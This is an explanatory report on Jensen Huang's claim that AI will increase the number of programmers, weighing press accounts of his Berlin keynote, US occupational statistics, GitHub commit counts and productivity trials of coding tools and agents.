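# Jensen Huang's claim that AI will increase the number of programmers

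## What did Jensen Huang say in Berlin?

On 21 October 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, said in a keynote speech at a company conference in Berlin that artificial intelligence will not eliminate programmers and that more people will write programs because of it. This contradicts the common prediction that AI systems able to write software will leave little work for today's programmers.

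Huang has led Nvidia since its founding in 1993. The company designs chips and software that AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use. *Nvidia CEO Huang pitches Europe to adopt AI in all industries* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, describes Nvidia as the most valuable publicly traded company in the world. Nvidia holds conferences called GTC around the world to explain new developments in AI and win customers. At the March 2026 conference, Huang counted 450 sponsoring companies and a thousand technical sessions, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote. For Berlin, Nvidia scheduled a two-hour keynote in the Tempodrom, a concert hall, and some 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists came.

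Much of the argument about programmers depends on coding agents. Taiwan's Central News Agency, in Newtalk's *黃仁勳柏林GTC推貨櫃式資料中心 看好實體AI潛力* (2026), describes an AI agent as a system that plans its own steps, uses tools and completes a task. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI agent that makes software. If someone asks it to let customers of a web shop change their delivery address, it looks through the existing code, plans and writes the change, runs the program, and uses the error messages to correct its work. It does this over many steps and with little human input.

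### The remark about programmers

The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported the remark in Hebrew on the day of the speech. In English translation, Huang said that some people think AI will bring the end of the road for code writers, "but the opposite is true". He said that "more people will write programs with the help of the new tools" and that every company will become an AI company. Huang spoke in English, so these quotations were translated into Hebrew and back, and we can't tell from them whether he said "programmers", "coders" or "developers".

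The sentences come at the end of a longer quotation that starts with Nvidia's part in inventing modern computing and a thousandfold growth in the processing power of its AI chips. The jump from chips to code writers to companies suggests that the reporter joined lines from separate parts of a long speech. If so, the reporter may have left out the reasons Huang gave on stage for his prediction. The quoted prediction about people writing programs also has no figure or date, so it commits Huang only to an increase.

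A note at the foot of the article discloses that the reporter attended as Nvidia's guest. This calls for some care, since a guest has an incentive to present the host's message favorably. But the article is not simply promotional, as it describes journalists in the hall applauding Huang's every sentence and points out that he did not say whether Nvidia's new security software would prevent the next attack by an out-of-control AI system. The more serious weakness is that we have only this one account of the remark about code writers.

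### One remark or two

A Chinese report from the same day, iFeng's *黄仁勋GTC柏林反驳AI终结软件论* ("Jensen Huang at GTC Berlin rebuts the theory that AI will end software", 2026), has a passage with a very similar structure but a different subject. In it, Huang disagrees with people who expect the end of software and tool companies. He argues that as AI agents do more of the work, the software tools people have already built will gain users.

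In this version of his argument, Huang reasons that scientists and engineers need laboratories, simulators and programs that solve equations, however intelligent they are. Agents, he argues, likewise need specialised tools to run experiments or process data. Programming was among the first fields where agents became useful, and its tools are simple. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a machine can run, or a Python programming environment is enough for some tasks. Agents in other industries will need a wider range of tools, such as software for fluid dynamics, quantum chemistry and industrial design.

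Nvidia illustrated the point with a film made with Dassault Systèmes, a French maker of engineering software. An agent adapted the door of a Volkswagen Golf for another Volkswagen model, the Tiguan, using design and simulation programs to test the result. The simulation revealed a vibration problem, the agent revised the design, and a human engineer reviewed the options and chose one. Huang expects tool companies to sell both their software and agents tuned to operate it. iFeng cautions that the argument supports Nvidia's expansion plans and that the demonstration came without data on cost or efficiency in large-scale use.

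There is a fair case that Huang made one remark that two reporters heard differently, rather than two separate remarks. Both versions begin with people who think AI means the end of something, turn to the opposite view, promise "more" of a group connected with tools, and close with companies turning into AI companies. A listener summarizing quickly could have turned "more users of software tools" into "more people writing programs with the new tools", or the other way round.

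However, a two-hour slot is long enough for both, and Huang had defended programmers before. InternetUA's *Глава Nvidia пояснив, чому ШІ не залишить програмістів без роботи* (2026) reports that in June he rejected the idea that the profession would die out.

Later coverage added to the confusion. On 22 October, Sina's *黄仁勋柏林 GTC 直言：AI 不会取代软件，工具产业迎来智能体时代* (2026), taken from the Chinese outlet Huanqiu, included the passage about software and tools but credited it to Ynetnews, ynet's English-language edition. The text follows iFeng's account nearly point for point, including the Volkswagen door. Either Ynetnews also published the software version, or Huanqiu misattributed it.

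The press reports do not give either passage in Huang's original English, so it is unclear whether he spoke of programmers and of software companies separately. Nvidia published a transcript of the March keynote, but no transcript of the Berlin one has been found. A recording that would settle the question probably exists, because Nvidia (2026) lists the keynote on its event page and offers replays of sessions there. The last part of ynet's quotation is better supported. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026), quotes him in English as saying that every company "will be an AI company".

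The two main English-language agency reports, from the Associated Press and Bloomberg, don't mention programmers. The Associated Press led with Europe's weakness in AI computing. Europe has only about 5% of the world's capacity, against 75% in the United States, and Huang was offering a data centre in a shipping container to help close the gap. Bloomberg stressed his appeal to European carmakers, banks and hospitals to adopt AI faster. The German agency dpa-AFX, in onvista's *ROUNDUP* (2026), led with his assurance that Europe would be a central player in the AI economy. *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product*, by the industry analyst Kerravala (2026), focuses on the speed of building data centres, their power supply and their security. If Huang did speak up for programmers, he did so in a short aside during a speech about selling infrastructure.

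According to The Business Times, Huang's trip was partly meant to persuade European politicians and business leaders that AI is safe. It came after two weeks of heavy losses in AI stocks, and a leading index of semiconductor shares had just had its longest run of losses since 2008. Huang had good reason to sound optimistic about jobs whether or not his prediction is true, so the fact that he made it is weak evidence for it.

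### His answers on jobs the next day

Huang took questions from journalists in Berlin on Thursday 22 October and told them, "Tell Europe: AI creates jobs", according to La Gazette France. He called for "responsible optimism" and criticised the people he calls doomers, who expect AI to escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. He also talked about jobs in his keynote. According to a Taiwanese account of the speech, udn's *輝達GTC大戲登場 黃仁勳：現正處於新工業革命開端 所有人獲利能力將提升*, he described each layer of the AI industry, from electricity up to applications, as a new industry that is adding jobs at remarkable speed.

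The Israeli business newspaper Globes has the fullest account of the exchange. Huang dismissed fears of widespread job losses, pointing to new AI start-ups and to the electricians, building workers and communications engineers whom data centres need. A questioner then asked about people already in work, especially office workers whose jobs automation might remove. Huang answered that it is the nature of the world for new industries and businesses to arise while old ones disappear. He said that some jobs become less needed while a need for others appears, and that he thought this was a good thing.

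He also expects AI to let workers take on more kinds of work. A plumber could offer design and planning, and a furniture seller could also work as an interior designer.

Huang said that if he were young today, he would want to be the best user of AI in the world, and would study tools like Claude Code and learn to direct agents. He called predictions that half of university graduates will find no work "ridiculous". He said all graduates should learn to use AI, which would make them enormously valuable to employers.

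These answers support the claim about programmers less than they first seem to. Electricians and building workers are not programmers, and software jobs could grow or decline during a boom in data centre construction. Huang conceded that some jobs are less needed than before but named no occupation, so programming could be one of them. His reply about graduates is closer to advice than to a forecast, because it depends on their learning to use AI, and it doesn't address what happens if everybody does. If every applicant can direct agents well, the skill gives none of them an advantage, and the number of jobs depends on how much work employers want done.

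Huang's most telling example is the plumber, who remains a plumber but can use AI to do some interior design. This is good for him and his customers, but may be less good for the designer he no longer has to hire. The same could happen with software. Many more people would do some programming, and professional programmers may gain or lose.

### Three things the claim could mean

Broadly, a programmer is anyone who writes software, including an engineer at a bank, a biologist who writes a script to sort data, and a teenager making a game. A professional programmer is paid to write it. Because the word has both senses and reports of Huang's remark differ, his claim could be about paid programmers, everyone who writes programs, or users of software tools.

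If the claim is about paid programmers, it means that employers will employ more people to make software than they otherwise would have, or at least more than they do now. Most readers will understand a denial that programmers are finished this way, because people fear job losses. This is also the most demanding of the three claims, because companies would have to want so much more software that the extra work outweighs the labour AI saves on each program.

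Huang's claim can be read as being about everyone who writes programs, including people who aren't paid to do it. ynet's wording fits this reading best. There, Huang rejects a prediction about programming as an occupation by saying that "the opposite is true" and that more people will write programs. Strictly speaking, that is not the opposite, because the number of professional programmers could still fall, just as the number of professional photographers can fall while far more people take photographs.

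It is also unclear what counts as writing a program. A shop owner can get a new ordering system by describing it to a coding agent, without ever looking at the code. Huang's phrase "the help of the new tools" suggests that he would count the shop owner. A stricter definition that included only people who can read and change the code themselves would give a much smaller number.

In iFeng's version, the claim is about users of software tools, and those users include AI agents. An agent that starts a fluid dynamics program a thousand times in a night increases the program's use without adding anyone to a profession. This claim is the easiest of the three to believe, but it implies almost nothing about jobs. It is also the closest to Nvidia's business. According to Globes, Huang told the journalists that he expects the company's software business to become very large as organisations adopt agents,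 and he mentioned a price of about $2,000 a year per processor for a package that runs agents.

Some of Huang's claims could easily be true while others are false. For example, an insurance company might cut its programmers from ten to six over three years, while two hundred of its claims handlers start making small programs for themselves with a coding agent, and the agents use the company's databases and calculation tools all day. Huang would be wrong about jobs, because the number of paid programmers would have fallen by 40%, but right that many more people write programs and that software tools are used more than ever.

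### Whom the US statistics count

There is no single count of programmers, even if only paid ones are included. US figures dominate this debate, and they use the Standard Occupational Classification, which has two separate occupations that people would ordinarily call "programmer".

Software developers study what users need, design programs to meet those needs, and build them or direct the work. Computer programmers, in the statistical sense, are a much smaller group with a narrower job. They write, change and test code, typically from specifications written by a developer or someone else. The boundary is blurry, since most developers write code too, and two people with the same daily routine can be classified differently.

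The answer depends on which of the two jobs is meant, because coding agents affect them differently. Turning a finished specification into working code is close to what a coding agent does. Working out what a hospital or a bank needs from a program, and settling disputes about it, is further from what the agent does on its own. So the number of computer programmers could shrink while the number of software developers grows, and a headline about "programmers" could correctly refer to either change. Some of the change may also come from reclassification, since an employer that gives its programmers broader duties and a developer's title moves them from one group to the other without hiring or dismissing anyone.

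Adding the two groups together gives a fuller but still incomplete count. Web developers, software testers and data scientists have their own categories, and many of them write code for much of the day. The statistics count an engineer or a financial analyst who programs every morning as an engineer or an analyst. People who write programs without pay, or at home with a coding agent, are not counted as programmers in any of these groups, although Huang's words, as ynet reports them, describe these people most directly.

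## How does Huang argue that AI creates programming jobs?

Reports of the Berlin remark don't include Huang's reasons, but he had given them at conferences and in interviews since the start of 2026. His argument depends on distinguishing the work that fills a programmer's day from the reason an employer wants a programmer. Two years earlier, he had seemed to many people to say that programming was finished.

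### From Dubai to Taipei

Huang made the earlier remark on 12 February 2024 at a conference for governments in Dubai, according to the World Governments Summit's *Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA* (2024). His interviewer, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, asked what people should teach their children. In *Full Interview*, a transcript from the software company Fireflies, Huang answers that speakers had been telling parents for ten or fifteen years that everybody should learn to program, and that the truth was "almost exactly the opposite". He said the job of companies like Nvidia was to make computers so easy to instruct that "nobody has to program". People would use ordinary language, and so "everybody in the world is now a programmer". If he were starting again, he would study human biology. Nvidia's own account of the event quotes the remark about programming in almost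 the same words, so it isn't a reporter's error.

He kept to this theme in 2025. At the Milken Institute's conference in May, he said that only about 30 million people in the world knew how to program, but that everyone in the room could program an AI because it understands whatever language they speak (transcript in Milken Institute, *A New Innovation Economy*, 2025). On 9 June, he told London Tech Week that there was a new programming language called "human" (Shibu, *Nvidia's CEO Says It No Longer Matters If You Never Learned*, 2025). He said people could get a program by asking the computer nicely, as they would ask a person.

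At the Milken conference he also said that people will lose their jobs not to an AI but to "somebody who uses AI". He keeps repeating this line, so press accounts date it differently. PC Gamer's *'People talk about AI reducing jobs, complete nonsense'* (2026) quotes it from a podcast that summer, and TechRadar (2025) from an Nvidia conference in October. On the podcast he applied it to programmers, saying that in future none of them would be able to hold their own "typing by themselves".

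At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Huang distinguished the purpose of a job from its tasks, LatestLY reports. In April he predicted that more people would be working at the end of this industrial revolution than at its beginning, according to Fortune (2026). Around the end of that month, he told the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, in an interview that it would be "hurtful" if warnings about AI put graduates off software engineering and the United States then needed more engineers than ever, Ma (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*.

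On 4 May he returned to the Milken conference, where he gave the fullest version of his argument. In the transcript, the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026), he says that "we're hiring more software engineers than ever". The next day, he said that AI "is doing nothing but creating jobs" at a Las Vegas conference held by ServiceNow, which sells software for running businesses, according to ServiceNow's *The top moments from Knowledge 2026* (2026).

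Huang made his bluntest statement in Taipei on 1 June 2026, when he called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense" and said that AI was causing companies to hire more software engineers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's CEO Says the Jobs Doomsayers Have It Backwards. Here's Why* (2026) dates this to 16 March, almost certainly by mistake, because SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's GTC Taipei 2026 keynote* (2026) published the same sentences on the day of the Taipei speech, and Nvidia (2026) lists the keynote for 1 June. PC Gamer also quotes Huang as saying that this "is going to show up in our economy somehow soon", a sentence that got less attention. He apparently did not think that economic figures showed it yet.

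### Did he change his mind?

Huang's remarks in Dubai and Taipei are mostly compatible, though they appear to conflict, because in Dubai he was talking about a skill and in Taipei about the number of jobs. If AI writes the code, knowing a language like C++ may lose its value while companies need more people to decide what the software should do, direct the agents and check the results. His statement that everybody is now a programmer is also consistent with his later remark in Berlin that more people will write programs.

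His advice to students did change, though. In *Nvidia-CEO*, the German technology magazine t3n took the Dubai remark to mean that the profession would die out, and asked German game developers about it. Paul Lawitzki, a programmer in Stuttgart, called the remark marketing talk and thought it negligent to trust an AI with complex software without checking its work. Kirk Lenke, who runs a studio in Hanover, expected more people to take up programming as AI made it more accessible, but still wanted children to learn it because it trains them to solve problems. Ben Lochmann, who heads a studio in Nuremberg, estimated that AI already made him 30 to 50% faster, but expected it to cause difficulties for programmers doing simpler work.

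Huang can consistently hold that not every child needs to program and that the country needs more software engineers, since most children will never become engineers. But in Dubai he made no exception for those who might. A seventeen-year-old in the audience would have had good reason to drop computer science, and two years later Huang was complaining about people who discouraged graduates from software engineering. In May 2026 he was also recommending skilled trades to new graduates because data centres need so many electricians and builders, according to Fortune (2026). His advice in Berlin, to learn to direct agents, fits both periods better than either earlier version of his advice.

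In Dubai, Huang said that people who understand farming, teaching or biology could now use the technology themselves. This is a more serious problem for his later argument because, if he was right, the world could get much more software without many more software engineers.

### The argument step by step

Huang has not set out his argument as a list, but his statements from 2026 amount to this:

1. The purpose of a software engineer's job is to solve problems and invent things. Writing code is a task that serves this purpose.
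2. AI does the task of writing code much faster than people do.
3. The world wants far more software than it has.
4. An engineer who uses AI therefore produces much more of value, for about the same salary.
5. Companies therefore hire more engineers.

Huang made the first point at the Milken conference with a joke, saying that when he arrived in America at the age of nine, he did not dream of typing all day. He said his own work is all talking and typing, and that he is working harder than ever even though machines are now superhuman at both. This is a good reply to the argument that programmers will no longer be needed because AI can write code.

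However, this argument only shows that people will still have something to do, not how many people it will take. A team of ten programmers can shrink to four and still have the same purpose. Huang's own job isn't evidence about numbers either, because a company needs one chief executive however productive he becomes.

The task makes up more of some jobs than others. Huang concedes that some jobs "are just basically the task", such as answering the phone to take restaurant reservations. He expects the receptionist to look after guests instead, but he also says that AI will eliminate some jobs. By the same test, workers classified as computer programmers in US statistics are more exposed than those classified as software developers. The distinction between writing code and solving problems also protects programmers only as long as AI can't do both.

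For the second step, Huang points to a near tripling of the changes programmers save to GitHub, a site where they store their code. In the third and most important step, he rejects the assumption that the world needs a fixed billion lines of code a day, Ma reports. "We need a trillion lines of code written," he said, and more than that, for problems in healthcare, science, manufacturing and retail. In July 2026 he told young founders in San Francisco that "the backlog of ideas" was so high that companies that automated programming could hire more software engineers and be more ambitious, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

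Huang acknowledges that his argument depends on people wanting more work done than they do today. At the Milken conference, he conceded that automation will put more and more people out of work if the work we want to do today is all that humanity will ever want. NDTV Profit (2026) similarly reports him saying that large job losses are unlikely unless "the world runs out of ideas".

But the number of programmers can fall long before anyone runs out of ideas. Huang's trillion lines of code are a thousand times a billion, so if agents let each engineer produce a thousand times as much code, today's engineers could write them all without new hires. Employment will grow only if demand for software from paying customers grows faster than each engineer's output.

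A backlog can also run out. Suppose a retailer has ten programmers, who each finish two programs a year, and a list of sixty programs it wants. The list would keep them busy for three years. If agents let each programmer finish six a year, they would clear the list in one year. The retailer would then need sixty worthwhile new ideas every year to keep the same ten people busy, and more than sixty before it had a reason to hire an eleventh.

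Huang combined the last two steps in Taipei, where he asked why a company wouldn't want more engineers if the world's developers could produce $9 trillion worth of work for $3 trillion in salaries. A worker who brings in three times their salary is worth hiring, but a company can also use the higher output to do the same work with fewer people. Its choice depends on how much more software its customers buy when software gets cheaper.

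### The radiologists

Huang's favourite example is radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He used it in Davos in January, at the Milken conference in May and again in July. TechRadar's *'You have to separate the task from the purpose of the job'* (2026) reports that he also used it at a conference of the software company Adobe. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Huang thinks Hinton was right about the technology, which he calls "completely superhuman" at studying scans, but wrong about the need for radiologists. In his account, AI let radiologists study more scans, hospitals accepted more patients and made more money, and so they wanted more radiologists.

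Data on the number of radiologists partly support Huang's argument. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study in the Journal of the American College of Radiology which found that the number of practising radiologists grew by about 12% from 2010 to 2022. A second study in the journal projects further growth of 25.7 to 40.3% by 2055. The profession had not collapsed when Hinton's five years ended in 2021, and he has since said that he spoke too broadly.

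This is good evidence against the idea that a job must disappear soon after AI becomes good at its best-known task, but much weaker evidence that AI creates jobs. Growth of 12% in twelve years is less than 1% a year, and half of that period came before Hinton's forecast. Doctors need about five years of specialist training after medical school, so most of the radiologists working in 2022 had chosen the field before anyone could see how AI would affect it. Hospitals also can't hire as many radiologists as they want, and the projection for 2055 has a wide range because it depends on whether the number of training places keeps growing.

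Programmers are also more vulnerable than radiologists because of differences between the two jobs. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that radiologists would turn to these other tasks if AI took over the reading. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes AI as helping radiologists analyse scans, whereas a coding agent can already write, run and correct a program itself. The law also restricts who may practise medicine but not who may write software, so a company faces fewer obstacles to replacing a programmer with an agent than a hospital does to replacing a radiologist.

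### Nvidia's own engineers

Huang often uses his own company as proof. In a 2025 talk to investors, published by Citadel Securities, he said that all of Nvidia's software engineers and chip designers use AI, mainly Cursor, an AI coding tool. In Las Vegas he said that his employees all use agents and have never been busier. In July 2026 he added that all his software engineers would rather build agents than write code in Python, a common programming language, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says his engineers would rather build agents than write code*. They now spend their days building agents, writing tests for them and designing limits on their behavior.

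If this description is right, it supports the first step of his argument, because the engineers' tasks have changed and they still have their jobs. It tells us less about how many engineers Nvidia employs, since people can also be busier because their employer has too few of them. The nearest thing to a headcount is Huang's statement in the Taipei speech that "all 40,000 engineers" had worked on Nvidia's newest computing system, according to *NVIDIA GTC Taipei 2026* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the highlights. This round number includes engineers of every kind, many of whom design hardware. Without an earlier figure for comparison, it does not show whether Nvidia is employing more programmers.

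Even fast growth in Nvidia's workforce would be weak evidence about other companies. Nvidia's data centre business had revenue of $75.2 billion in a single quarter, according to PC Gamer. A company with sales like that would probably be hiring with or without coding agents.

Suppose AI lets every engineer do 50% more work. A company whose workload doubles will then need a third more engineers, instead of twice as many as before. Its chief executive can truthfully say that the company adopted AI and hired more people. A company with a steady workload can do the same work with a third fewer engineers. Most banks, insurers and public authorities are closer to the second case than Nvidia is, and Nvidia's growth comes from other companies' spending on AI.

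His evidence from the rest of the AI industry has the same weakness. According to Ma, Huang estimates that AI has created more than half a million jobs in the last few years, because companies that adopt it grow faster and hire more people. But companies that are already growing can best afford to adopt AI. At the Milken conference he said that AI start-ups are "hiring like crazy" and that the $100 billion that investors put into start-ups the year before "all went to jobs". But some of that money was presumably spent on chips, since in the same conversation he described leading AI companies as racing to get more computing capacity.

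### Who gains from which forecast

Nvidia makes money when other companies use a lot of computing power, and agents need a lot of it. Huang told the Milken audience that an agent needs about a thousand times as much computation as earlier generative AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang on why 'agentic' will rewire a $50 trillion economy* that a day later Huang put the increase at 1,000%, which would be only elevenfold. Nvidia benefits in either case. "Compute is revenue," Huang said in Taipei, and "the more you buy, the more you make". An engineer who directs agents all day uses far more computing power than one who types code, so Nvidia would benefit from a world with many engineers and many agents.

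He also needs people to feel comfortable with AI, and a forecast of more jobs helps with that. At the Milken conference, he said his greatest concern was that frightening stories would make Americans too afraid to use it.

But Nvidia could also do well if companies replaced their engineers, because the agents that took over would run on its chips. Huang sounds different when he talks to investors. In the Citadel Securities talk, he described labour as an industry that technology companies can sell to for the first time. He expected companies to employ "digital humans" alongside real ones, including digital software engineers, and thought AI coding could be a market worth a couple of trillion dollars, not far below the $3 trillion he says the world's programmers earn. He spoke of augmenting workers, not replacing them, but companies would have to pay for the AI. If the new software doesn't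 bring in enough extra revenue, an obvious way to do that is to spend less on salaries.

Companies that sell automation have a reason to contradict Huang and predict that AI will eliminate jobs. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that half of all junior office jobs could disappear within five years, perhaps within one, and that unemployment could climb to 20%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so the warning is also a claim to employers that its product can do an employee's work. Huang has said that chief executives who make such predictions have a "God complex", and that Amodei thinks AI is very scary "but only they should do it".

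Still, the warnings aren't simply advertising, since they also invite regulation and public anger. Both Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, have since softened their forecasts. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei now says automation may expand people's responsibilities, and that Altman said in May 2026 there will be no global "jobs apocalypse". Nvidia has invested in both their companies, so it also profits when their automation sells well, regardless of how this affects the number of programmers.

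## Have AI tools tripled programmers' output?

AI tools probably haven't tripled programmers' output. Commits, the sets of changes that programmers and their agents save to GitHub, seem to have nearly tripled between 2025 and spring 2026. But in companies where researchers studied coding agents during that period, programmers finished roughly 25 to 50% more work. The difference matters because Huang bases his hiring forecast on the tripling.

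### The 9 trillion dollars

In his Taipei speech, Huang said that 30 million software developers earn about $3 trillion a year, according to PC Gamer. udn's *黃仁勳駁AI搶飯碗* puts the number of developers at 30 to 40 million and reports his claim that, with the help of agents, the same people now produce nearly three times as much, or $9 trillion worth of work. PC Gamer found it unclear where he got these numbers.

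The salaries average $100,000 if there are 30 million developers, or $75,000 if there are 40 million. The headcount is reasonable. SlashData, a firm that surveys developers, estimated in early 2025 that there were about 36 million professional developers, or 47 million including students and hobbyists. The pay looks too high. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in May 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, but only about 1.7 million people held that job. For 30 million developers to average $100,000, the other 28 million would have to average about $98,000, but many of them work in countries such as India and Brazil, where programmers earn far less.

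The claim of a tripling depends on how Huang gets from $3 trillion to $9 trillion, not on whether the wage bill is inflated. He seems to multiply what developers earn by the growth in the number of changes they save. But developers' work may be worth much more or less than their salaries, and three times as much code is unlikely to be worth three times as much. A hospital will first build the programs it needs most, such as one that warns doctors of dangerous drug combinations. If its programmers then have time for two more programs, those might save a few clerks an hour a week.

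An extra $6 trillion would also be noticeable. In the same speech, Huang put the industries that software affects at about $100 trillion, so the gain would be 6% of their output. But Huang himself spoke of the effect as still to come.

### What GitHub's numbers count

The tripling figure comes from counts of GitHub commits. According to udn, Huang said there were about 300 million commits in 2023, 400 million in 2024 and 500 million in 2025, and almost three times as many in the first months of 2026. In SiliconANGLE's account, the growth was slower, with commits nearly tripling between 2023 and early 2026.

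GitHub's own figures are very different. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), gives a total of 986 million commits for 2025, about twice Huang's number. In April 2026 Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, said there had been 1 billion commits in 2025 and there were now 275 million a week (quoted in Willison 2026). That would be a fourteenfold increase.

Most of the contradictions disappear if the 986 million are pushes rather than commits. Programmers usually save commits on their own computers and then send them to GitHub in a "push", which can contain one commit or twenty. The Octoverse report gives an average of 82.19 million pushes a month in 2025, and twelve times that is 986 million. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses "pushes" in its title and "commits" in its text for the same number. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s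 a lot of commits* (2026) reports 27.7 million commits to public projects in one week of autumn 2025, which also fits this explanation. At that rate there would be 1.4 billion commits a year from public projects alone, and these account for less than a fifth of the activity on GitHub.

Huang's figures make more sense as monthly totals than as yearly ones. Basil's Workshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests* reports that GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, gave a figure of 1.4 billion commits in spring 2026. This is probably for a month, because Daigle's 275 million a week comes to about 1.2 billion a month. Fedorov's figure is also 2.8 times 500 million, which matches Huang's "nearly triple". If the 500 million were for a whole year, as udn presents it, commits would have risen more than thirtyfold, which nothing else supports. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* obtained data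 from GitHub showing the load on its systems rising about 3.5 times over two years.

Other counts use different definitions. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports close to 5 billion commits for 2025. That total adds up the commits that each country's public projects send and receive, and it excludes some automated activity.

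Huang is probably right that commits nearly tripled, and agents are the likely cause. GitHub (2026) dates the surge to the second half of December 2025, when agentic work "accelerated sharply". The company had been planning for ten times its current scale, but four months later, in February, it had concluded that it needed to prepare for thirty times.

However, commits record activity, and a commit can be any size. A programmer who repairs an order form might save one commit. An agent might save six for the same repair: one each for the form, the database and a test, then three to correct its own mistakes. The count also includes programs nobody uses and code deleted the next day.

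Merged pull requests are a stricter measure. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project, and merging it means accepting those changes. Merged pull requests roughly doubled, from an average of 43.2 million a month in 2025 to 90 million in spring 2026, while commits nearly tripled. Agents opened many of the additional pull requests. Longport's *AI Agents Arrive, GitHub Is "Swamped"* reports about 4 million pull requests from agents in September 2025 and more than 17 million in March 2026. Cross-border work grew much more slowly. According to GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update*, pushes and pull requests from developers in one country to public projects in another rose 16% from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026.

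These totals cover everyone with an account, so none of them measures output per professional programmer. The number of accounts grew by about a quarter in the year the Octoverse report covers. Pushes also grew by a quarter, so the average account pushed no more often than the year before. GitHub calls its figures "observational signals rather than causal claims".

### Trials with and without AI

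To measure how AI affects programmers' output, researchers need to compare similar programmers, or similar tasks, with and without AI. The best way to do this is to decide at random who may use it.

The largest early trials tested GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that developers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks, and that less experienced developers gained the most. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that senior developers who already knew their code well gained little or nothing. In a separate paper, Cui's team estimated that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9 to 21.8% at Microsoft but only 7.5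 to 8.7% at Accenture.

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a smaller trial with 16 experienced developers who maintained open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach (2026) notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

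This is good evidence that programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them, but it is out of date as an estimate of how much AI changes their speed. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

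METR considers the new results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some off. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI saves the most time. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

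*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, gives an idea of the size of this bias. It estimated a speedup of 6% for all tasks and 12% for those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Adding more tasks of the second kind would raise the average, but only tasks with far larger speedups could bring it close to a tripling.

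In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. But the same people estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The lowest estimates came from METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### Coding agents in companies

Cui's trials predate coding agents, and METR's second trial missed many of the people who rely on them most. Two company studies from 2026 provide some of the missing evidence, although neither could assign agents at random.

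*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's similar Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. It used the records of colleagues who never used either agent to estimate how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without one. Over the next 115 days, the engineers merged 24% more than this estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The same calculation correctly showed no effect when it was repeated as if the agents had arrived in October 2025. The gain had not faded significantly by the end of April.

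The full effect of AI at Microsoft is probably larger than 24%, because that figure only measures what agents added, and engineers there had already been able to use older versions of Copilot for years. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five days or more. But engineers may both use the agent more and merge more in weeks when they have a lot of simple coding to do, which could explain some of the difference. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI coding tools.

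The most impressive result comes from a mid-sized software company, where the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company placed no limit on what they could spend on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from the company's 802 developers. In early 2025 the average active developer wrote 21.2 a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

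Not all of the increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, to separate AI's effect from other changes at the company. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and kept rising the longer they used it.

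The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers didn't hit the target by splitting their work into smaller ones. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A bank or public authority that mostly maintains old programs may therefore gain much less. He and his colleagues regard their result as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

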